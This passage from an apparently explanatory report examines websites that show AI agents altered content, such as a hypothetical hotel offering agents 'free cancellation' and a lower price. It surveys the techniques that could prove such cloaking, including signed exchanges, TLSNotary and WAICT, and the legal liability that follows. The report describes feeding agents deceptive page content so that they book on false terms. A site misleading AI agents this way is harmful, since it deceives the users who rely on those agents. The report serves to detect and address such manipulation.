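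The signature is even weaker evidence of who received the page. It covers the address but not the request's User-Agent string, and a site can sign several versions of the same page. Yasskin allows this so that older versions can stay in use, but warns that a publisher could sign "lots of copies" and use them to track individual users. The Miramar could sign one page with €140 and another with €120, and both signatures would be valid. If Ana obtained both, with overlapping dates, she would have strong evidence that the hotel had issued two prices at once, but she couldn't prove which visitors got which price.

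Chrome's developers announced in January 2019 that they planned to support the format (Ueno, 2019, *Intent to Ship*). Edge and Opera, which use the same underlying software, also support it, but *Signed HTTP Exchanges (SXG)*, from Can I use, lists no version of Firefox or Safari that does. Sites that adopted the format usually sent the signed copy to crawlers and an unsigned one to browsers, so few people could have saved a signed page by visiting the site.

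Most services that supported signed exchanges have now ended. Cloudflare disabled the feature in October 2025 and ended its support in June 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026). On 1 July, Google stopped asking publishers to configure signed exchanges for AMP, its format for fast mobile pages. Later that month, Google Trust Services, the company's certificate business, announced that it would stop issuing the necessary certificates around 30 September because the standard "was not widely adopted" (*Signed HTTP Exchange issuance ending September 30, 2026*, 2026).

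### Signed responses

A site can also sign its responses with RFC 9421, the standard some agents already use to sign their requests. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures* explains that some applications need to tie a message to their own key, separately from TLS. Proxies and other software often alter parts of a message in transit, so the sender chooses which parts to sign. To sign a page, the server would hash the content, put the hash in a header and sign that header.

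What the signature can prove depends on which parts the server signs. If the Miramar signed only the hash, Ana could prove that the hotel had issued a page with €120, but not when or at which web address. The hotel could also sign the date and the address, and the standard lets a server sign parts of the request together with its response. A signature covering the price, the date and the agent's name would be the hotel's own statement of what it had offered to whom, which none of the other signatures here can provide. It still wouldn't show what other visitors got.

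Browsers use a small part of this today. WICG's *Signature-based Integrity* gives an example in which a server sends a script with its hash, a public key and a signature. The page that loads the script specifies the expected key, and the browser checks the signature before running the script. In its *Intent to Ship*, Chromium planned to release the feature to all users in Chrome 141. Chromium's browser compatibility data lists it as available in that version but not in Firefox or Safari.

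This protects a page from tampered scripts. Browsers don't require a hotel to sign its prices, and the feature accepts any script signed with the right key, so the key's owner can sign as many versions as it likes. The larger problem is that signing is optional. A hotel that lies only to agents has every reason not to sign the page it serves them, and since hardly any hotels sign their pages, a missing signature would look normal.

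### A third party inside the connection

TLSNotary doesn't need the hotel's cooperation. It brings a third party, called a notary, into the agent's side of the connection, so that the agent never has the complete keys while the page is arriving. A notarised visit to the Miramar would work like this:

1. The agent opens a connection to the hotel together with the notary. Each has a share of the secret keys, and neither can use the keys alone.
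2. They jointly encrypt the agent's request, using a technique that lets two computers calculate a result without showing each other their inputs.
3. The hotel's server replies as it would to anyone else.
4. The agent and the notary jointly check and decrypt the reply, but only the agent can read it.
5. The agent produces a coded commitment to the text, which fixes the text without revealing it, and the notary signs the commitment.
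6. In a later dispute, the agent reveals the line with the price. Anyone can check it against the notary's signature and check the server's identity against its certificate.

The agent can't forge a reply because the notary withholds its share of the keys, according to TLSNotary's *Notarization Phase*. The agent can also reveal some passages and keep others secret (TLSNotary, *Notarization*), so Ana could prove the price without showing her name or her other bookings. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (Kalka and Kirejczyk, 2024) notes that the site doesn't have to change anything or give permission.

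*DECO* (2019) describes a similar system for supplying web data to programs that run on blockchains. The system can also prove a statement about the data without revealing the data itself. For example, Ana could prove that the price was below €140 while keeping the exact figure private, though this would be more useful for a bank balance than for a hotel bill.

These proofs depend on the notary's honesty. If the notary gave the agent its share of the keys, the agent could forge any price. An AI company that ran both the agent and the notary would therefore have little more than an ordinary signed log. A notary run by a consumer organisation, or by several organisations in turn, would be more convincing. An honest notary can also record when the connection happened, so the hotel couldn't claim that the price was from last winter.

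The proof includes the request, so the agent can reveal that it called itself "ChatGPT-User" and was shown a price of €120. If it signed the request, it can reveal the signature too. But the request doesn't contain the network address it came from, so it would be harder to prove that the hotel served a different page because of the address. The special software may also have an unusual TLS fingerprint, which could lead the hotel to send it a different page.

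TLSNotary works but is not yet part of ordinary browsing. It is more than ten years old, and a research lab of the Ethereum Foundation rebuilt it in 2022 and now develops it. No major AI assistant seems to notarise its visits. An assistant's operator would have to start notarising before anything went wrong, because a notary can't join a connection that has already ended.

### Public logs of a site's versions

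Another approach is to require a site to publish a record of every version it sends. Browser makers, Cloudflare and developers of encrypted messaging services are working on one such system, Web Application Integrity, Consistency and Transparency (WAICT). They want to stop a messaging site from secretly sending one user a script that steals her messages while everyone else gets the legitimate script. This is close to Ana's problem, because the attack works only if the victim can't compare her copy with anyone else's. An earlier academic system, *WAIT* (2021), also had the browser check a web application against a public log.

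Rosenberg, in *Improving the trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web*, explains how WAICT would work:

1. The site makes a list, called a manifest, with a hash of each file a browser might load.
2. It adds the manifest's hash to a public log. Each new entry in the log includes a hash of everything before it, so nobody can change an old entry without changing all the later ones.
3. Independent organisations called witnesses check that the operator has only added to the log, and then sign its current state.
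4. The site sends its visitors the manifest with proof that it is in the log.
5. The browser checks the proof, the witnesses' signatures and the files, and rejects any script that doesn't match.

A site that joined this system couldn't send one visitor a secret script if the visitor's browser made the checks. The site could leave the system, but the log would record that. Rosenberg also suggests a waiting period, such as 24 hours, so that an attacker couldn't leave and immediately send a malicious script.

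The system wouldn't guarantee that everyone gets the same version, as Rosenberg says in a section headed "(Not) Achieving Consistency". The witnesses' signatures might last a week, during which a site could send an older version to some visitors and a newer one to others, perhaps depending on their location or cookies. The log would contain both versions, so an auditor could find them, but it wouldn't record who received which. Rosenberg thinks auditors could manage eight valid versions at a time, but not 100,000.

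This design doesn't suit hotel prices well. A hotel that changed its price every hour would produce 168 versions of the page in a week, even if it never personalised anything. Most hotels also keep prices in a database and insert them when a visitor asks for the page. The Miramar could log a script that displays whatever price the server sends, then send agents a price of €120 and people a price of €140, and every browser check would succeed. WAICT could help Ana only if the log also covered the text of the page and her agent checked it. Even then, a dishonest hotel wouldn't have to join.

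WAICT is still a prototype. Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* (2026) announced an early version in Firefox Nightly, the test edition of Firefox, where users must turn it on. Mozilla called it "not a finished solution". In June 2026, Huigens (2026) described the specifications as drafts and the Firefox version as experimental.

### What Ana could prove about the €120 price

A confirmation email from the hotel may be Ana's simplest and best evidence. If it gives the price as €120, she doesn't need to reconstruct the page. Many mail systems sign the messages they send, so an expert may be able to confirm that the email came from the hotel's domain. If the email lists €140, she at least learns about the difference before she travels.

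Without an email, she has only her agent's log. She could ask the agent to open the page again while she opens it in her own browser. If the agent still gets €120 and she still gets €140, the hotel will struggle to claim that the agent invented the price. But this would only show what the page serves at the time of the test, and the hotel may have removed the rule by then.

An AI company that wanted stronger evidence would have to collect it during the original visit. It could have an independent notary take part in three visits within a minute, first as an ordinary browser, then as the agent, then as a browser again:

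| Time | Visitor | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Browser | €140 |
| 10:00:20 | Agent | €120 |
| 10:00:40 | Browser | €140 |

The notary's signatures would establish that all three pages came from the hotel and when it served them. As in the October 2026 survey of popular sites, the second browser visit rules out an ordinary change to the page. The hotel could still say that it was testing two prices at random and the agent happened to get the lower one. If each visit had an even chance of either price, this exact pattern would occur by luck one time in eight. The chance of it occurring in five sets of visits in a row would be about one in 33,000 (8⁵ = 32,768).

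That calculation works only if the hotel can't recognise a returning visitor, so each visit has to start without cookies. The browser visits also need IP addresses that the hotel can't link to the AI company. Those addresses should be in the agent's region, or the hotel can blame the difference on location.

This is far too much work for one hotel bill, but an AI company could do it for a small sample of visits, or after an ordinary recheck found a difference. The table lists what each kind of record could contribute and whether anyone can use it in late 2026.

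| Record | Did the page come from the hotel? | When did the hotel send it? | Did only agents get €120? | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's log or screenshot | Only if one trusts whoever kept it | Only if one trusts whoever kept it | Covers the agent's copy only | In use |
| Web archive | Yes, if the court accepts the archive's account | Yes, for the archive's own visit | Covers the crawler's copy only | In use, but many news sites block it |
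| Ordinary TLS connection | No proof for a third party | No proof for a third party | No | In use on almost every site |
| Signed HTTP exchange | Yes | Within a week at best, and the signer picks the date | No, the hotel can sign both prices | Mostly withdrawn |
| Signed response | Yes | If the hotel signs the date | Covers the agent's copy, if the hotel signs the request too | In Chrome for scripts, not for prices |
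| TLSNotary | Yes, if the notary is honest | Yes, if the notary records the time | Yes, with notarised browser visits for comparison | Working software, apparently unused by major assistants |
| DECO | Yes, to the party that took part in the check | Yes, if that party records the time | Yes, with browser visits for comparison | Research design |
| WAICT | Yes, for files in the log | Within the period of the witnesses' signatures | No, it can reveal two versions but not who got them | Prototype in Firefox Nightly |

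## Legal liability for false statements made only to an agent

Suppose Ana's agent books a room at the Miramar after reading "free cancellation", and Ana can prove that human visitors saw "no refunds". She still has a legal problem, because the hotel made the false statement to software and she never read it.

In common-law countries such as England, the United States and Singapore, someone who sues over a lie generally has to prove that the other side made a statement, knew it was false and meant it to reach her. She also has to prove that she relied on it and lost something as a result. A claim for breach of contract requires her to prove less, and regulators can often act before anyone has lost money.

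No court or regulator seems to have ruled on a false statement shown only to an AI agent. The rules below concern older kinds of software or AI agents in general, so applying them to the Miramar is inference. *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (PYMNTS, 2026) called even the broader question of who is liable when an agent harms consumers "wide open".

### The statement and its falsity

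If the hotel argued that its server made the statement, the argument would probably fail in the United States under the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. Every state except New York has adopted this model law, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts at least partly without a person's review, which covers both the Miramar's web server and Ana's assistant. The official comments treat such a program as a tool and attribute its actions to the person who uses it. UETA covers transactions, not fraud, but a court would probably attribute the statement to the hotel in a fraud case too.

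Whether the statement was false depends on what the hotel does next. If it refunds Ana, the offer was true, and the hotel gave agents' users better terms. If it refuses, it has to explain why its server offered free cancellation. A hotel that forgot to update an old copy of its page could call it a mistake, but the Miramar can't easily do so because its developer wrote a rule to change that line for agents.

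An omission is harder to challenge as a lie than a false statement is. In the English case *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer bought new oats and later said he had believed they were old. One judge wrote, in a passage later quoted by the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020), that a seller who merely fails to correct a buyer's false impression commits no fraud. A shop that removes bad reviews from the page it serves to AI agents could use this argument, although removing text that human visitors can see goes further than staying silent. Consumer protection law is more useful here because it usually covers misleading omissions.

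### Lies told to a machine

In *Renault v Fleetpro* (2007), an English High Court judge concluded that a person can commit deceit by lying to a machine. Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court* explains that Renault offered discounts to members of a British pilots' association. Fleetpro took the orders and passed 217 to Renault in ten months, but only three came from people who qualified. Fleetpro's director emailed the orders with the pilots' discount code, and a Renault assistant typed them into the company's computer.

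Judge Richard Seymour saw "no objection in principle" to treating this as a lie told to the computer, provided the machine was set up to process the false information differently than it would have processed the truth. Renault still lost its case because it had made a profit on every car.

The ruling helps Ana but doesn't settle her case. People at Renault had handled Fleetpro's emails before the computer received the code, and the claim failed anyway, so the point about machines didn't affect the result. Renault's computer also applied the discount by a fixed rule, whereas a language model's choices can vary. Ana could try to meet the judge's condition by having her agent repeat the task with each version of the page. If it chose the Miramar in 18 of 20 runs with "free cancellation" and in none of 20 with "no refunds", she would have good evidence that the lie decided the booking.

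Criminal law in England is clearer. Section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006* makes it an offence to dishonestly make a false representation, intending to gain or to cause someone a loss. Under section 2(5), a representation can count as made when someone submits it to a machine designed to receive, pass on or answer messages, even if no person is involved, so a statement made only to an AI assistant can count.

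The prosecution would have to prove that whoever was responsible for the line acted dishonestly, intended to make a gain or cause a loss, and knew the line was or might be untrue or misleading. It wouldn't have to prove that Ana read the line, relied on it or lost money. Even so, the police are unlikely to investigate one hotel bill. The Act also applies in Wales and Northern Ireland but, with one minor exception, not in Scotland, according to the Home Office's explanatory notes (2006).

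### Reliance through an agent

Ana's reliance is easiest to prove if the assistant tells her about the free cancellation and she books the room herself. American common law generally covers a lie that reaches its victim through someone else, if the liar intended or had reason to expect this and the lie influenced the victim. For example, a company that gives a credit agency false accounts can be liable to a lender who relies on the agency's report. This rule fits the Miramar's case well, because an assistant looks for rooms on someone else's behalf and the hotel can only expect it to pass the offer on.

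If the agent books the room without telling Ana the terms, she never forms a belief about them, so she would have to argue that her agent's reliance counts as hers. That argument would be straightforward with a human travel agent, but the common law generally treats only people and organisations as agents. UETA's official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool with "no independent volition of its own". But they also allow for the possibility that AI may one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leave courts free to adapt the definition of an electronic agent.

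Treating software as a tool can both help and hurt Ana. The hotel can argue that a tool has no beliefs, so nobody was deceived. Judge Seymour's condition largely avoids this problem because it concerns how the machine processed the false information rather than any belief.

But if a tool has no beliefs, it has no knowledge that the hotel could attribute to Ana either. This would matter if her agent had also read "no refunds" in a search engine's summary and ignored it. American law generally treats what a human agent knows about a job as known to the person the agent works for, so the hotel could otherwise argue that Ana knew the truth. In England, that argument would probably fail even if the agent were human. Judge Seymour followed a 1914 ruling that a liar can't escape liability on the ground that the victim's agent knew the truth.

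If American courts extended the rule to software, they would need to limit it. Treating Ana as knowing everything in her agent's training data would make little sense. A court could reasonably treat her as knowing only what the agent read while working on her booking.

### Contracts made by programs

Ana may not need to prove that the hotel lied if free cancellation was part of her contract. Under section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* enacts this rule almost word for word. Under UETA, ordinary contract law determines the terms, which could well include an offer that the hotel's server made and Ana's agent accepted.

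UETA also has a special rule for errors, but it probably wouldn't help her. The rule lets a person undo certain mistakes made when dealing with another party's program, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100. According to the official comments, the general law of mistake covers errors made by an electronic agent.

The best-known case on mistakes in contracts between programs is *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. After a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine, B2C2's program sold cryptocurrency to other traders on the exchange at far above the market price. Quoine reversed the trades. When B2C2 sued, Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake.

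A mistake by one party can make a contract void if the other party knew about it, but neither side knew these trades were happening. The court therefore looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the contract was formed. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and whether he was acting to exploit that mistake. He had no such plan, so the trades stood.

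The Miramar's developer would have more trouble with this question. Every agent that accepts the altered offer is mistaken about the hotel's cancellation terms because of a rule he wrote. The court limited its reasoning to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Ana's assistant isn't deterministic, but the reasoning may still apply because the Miramar's rule is, and the court was concerned with what the party that benefits from the mistake knew.

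The hotel could point out that the court refused to help traders who had chosen to let programs make contracts without a final review. Ana made a similar choice. But the court left open the possibility of intervening when a programmer designed an algorithm to exploit a mistake, or learned of the mistake later and let the program keep running.

One judge, Jonathan Mance, would have made it easier to undo the trades. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, his dissent would let a court set a contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have found it obvious that a fundamental error had occurred. Ana could then rely on the two versions of the page without having to prove what the developer was thinking.

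Under the majority's approach, the mistake must also be about a term of the contract, such as a cancellation right, and not just a reason for making it. A false biography or doctored review usually isn't a term, so arguing mistake would be much less useful to an employer who hired someone like Natalie Carter because of a cloaked résumé.

### Consumer protection agencies

In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the FTC enforces it. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning it would probably affect what they do. The FTC doesn't have to show that a consumer lost money.

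Free cancellation is clearly material to someone who asked for it. The altered page was likely to mislead people through their assistants' answers, even if the hotel argues that it misled no consumers because every person who opened its page saw "no refunds". When a practice mainly targets one group, the FTC judges reasonableness from that group's perspective. Here, that group is people who use AI agents, and it seems reasonable for them to trust an answer that cites the hotel's own website.

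The closest FTC statement seems to be its August 2026 warning to businesses that setting prices by analysing customers' personal data could break consumer law (CBS News, *FTC says "personalized pricing" based on consumer data could violate the law*). This could apply to a hotel that uses Ana's booking history to charge her more when her agent logs in. It would be less relevant to the cancellation line, because the Miramar changes that for every agent it recognises.

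The FTC might also consider suppliers who sell tools for altering the pages agents see. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, dissented, arguing that a developer shouldn't be penalised just because others could misuse a general-purpose tool (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A company that only converts pages to Markdown could make the same argument, but the argument would be much weaker for a company that wrote the false claims itself.

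The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) has a similar test. It prohibits false information that is likely to make an average consumer make a decision about a purchase that she wouldn't otherwise have made. It covers commercial practices connected with selling to consumers, and that definition doesn't require the consumer to read the text herself. EU countries must also give consumers harmed by such practices access to remedies such as compensation or ending the contract. A national court would still have to decide whether misleading a consumer's software counts as misleading her.

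In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) warns that the regulator can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. A hotel group with a turnover of £20 million could face a fine of up to £2 million, far more than it would lose by refunding one guest. Under the guidance, businesses are responsible for the AI agents they use, but it doesn't discuss content that a business shows only to its customers' agents.

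British regulators have started to look at those agents too. MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which includes the CMA, warned in April 2026 that autonomous systems were blurring liability. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, the DRCF (2026) described what its members expect from companies that sell these agents.

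### Labels that only software reads

*Time* labels the advertisements in the pages it serves to AI agents, but the people who rely on those agents may never see the label. An advertiser could argue that telling a consumer's agent is the same as telling the consumer. In the US, it could cite the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), under which a person can receive an electronic record without being aware of it.

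This argument is weak because UETA covers only whether the record was received. If another law requires a business to display information in a certain way, the business still has to do so. The FTC's enforcement policy on deceptively formatted advertisements (2016) applies the usual test of whether a practice is likely to mislead reasonable consumers, and a label can't prevent that if it never reaches them. The publisher has a good defence if the assistant's answer includes the label, but relying on the label is much harder to justify if the publisher knows that assistants usually leave it out.

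EU law is more explicit. The directive bans paid promotion in editorial content unless the trader makes the payment clear in the content or through images or sounds "clearly identifiable by the consumer". A label in a file that the consumer's browser never receives seems unlikely to qualify.

The AI company may also be responsible, since it controls the final answer. If its software reads a "sponsored content" label but presents the claim as neutral fact, it has removed the information that would have protected the user. But this wouldn't necessarily excuse the publisher or the advertiser, since both knew that people wouldn't see the original page.

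### Ana's claims against the hotel

Suppose Ana tells her agent to book two nights with free cancellation for no more than €320. The agent reads the Miramar's altered page and pays €280 in advance. Ana's trip falls through, and the hotel keeps the money. Her main claims would be:

| Claim | What Ana has to prove | What she could recover | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Free cancellation was a term of the booking | €280 | Her agent may have accepted "no refunds" at the checkout |
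| Mistake | The hotel knew of a mistake about the terms | €280, if the contract is void | Proving what the developer or hotel knew |
| Deceit | The hotel lied knowingly, and the lie caused her loss | Whatever the lie cost her | Only software may have relied on the lie |

Her damages for deceit depend on what she would have done without the lie. If her agent would have found a refundable room for €310, she would have got all her money back after cancelling, so the lie cost her €280. If every other room was non-refundable and she would have booked one anyway, she might recover nothing for deceit but could still win €280 for breach of contract. If she stays at the Miramar as planned, she may have no loss, the same problem Renault had.

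### The hotel's defences

The hotel could point to terms of use that ban AI agents, or that exclude liability for what its website shows them. After Perplexity's dispute with Amazon, websites can still regulate access through their terms, so the hotel might have its own claim against Ana or the agent's provider. But the hotel's statement is still false even if the agent broke those terms, and English courts don't let a business exclude liability for its own fraud. Terms are a better defence if the agent had to accept them at the checkout. In an example from UETA's official comments, someone who clicks "I agree" after having the chance to read a condition is bound by it.

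The public page is a more serious defence, because Ana could have found "no refunds" by opening it. Under English law, a person who lies generally can't escape liability by showing that the victim could have discovered the truth. American states usually require reliance to be justifiable, so a court might ask whether the assistant advised her to check the page. If she saw "no refunds" before the booking became final, she will struggle to claim she relied on the opposite. An email correcting the terms after the hotel has taken her money wouldn't have the same effect.

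Finally, the hotel could argue that the agent had no authority to act for Ana. But she asked it to book the room, and if it couldn't make a contract for her, the hotel has no contract that lets it keep her €280.

### The agent provider's liability

Ana could also claim against the company that provided her agent. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* asks whether users should pay when agents make erroneous purchases, and suggests that such purchases can be valid under UETA. If Ana's purchase is valid, she has a contract with the hotel, but the provider might still owe her compensation.

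In Britain, the CMA holds a business responsible for its AI agent as it would for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. A travel company that offers Ana a booking agent therefore can't simply blame the company that designed it. The CMA says a business that offers to find the cheapest deals, for example, should give accurate results and disclose important limitations and how much of the market it searched. A provider that promises verified cancellation terms but checks only the page sent to its own agent might struggle to meet that standard.

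The CMA's research on agents also suggests clear liability when an agent acts outside a customer's instructions. Ana asked for a room she could cancel and got one she couldn't, but her agent had followed her instructions using the page it received. Without a specific promise from the agent's provider, she might have to prove that the provider was careless. The provider could respond that major assistants don't seem to compare agent and human pages. This defence would be much weaker if other users had already reported the Miramar and the provider kept booking rooms there.

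The provider is also better placed than Ana to pursue the hotel. One guest is unlikely to sue over €280, but if the hotel misled 300 of the provider's users in the same way, their losses would total €84,000. The provider could refund them, take over their claims where the law allows it, and use its logs as evidence.
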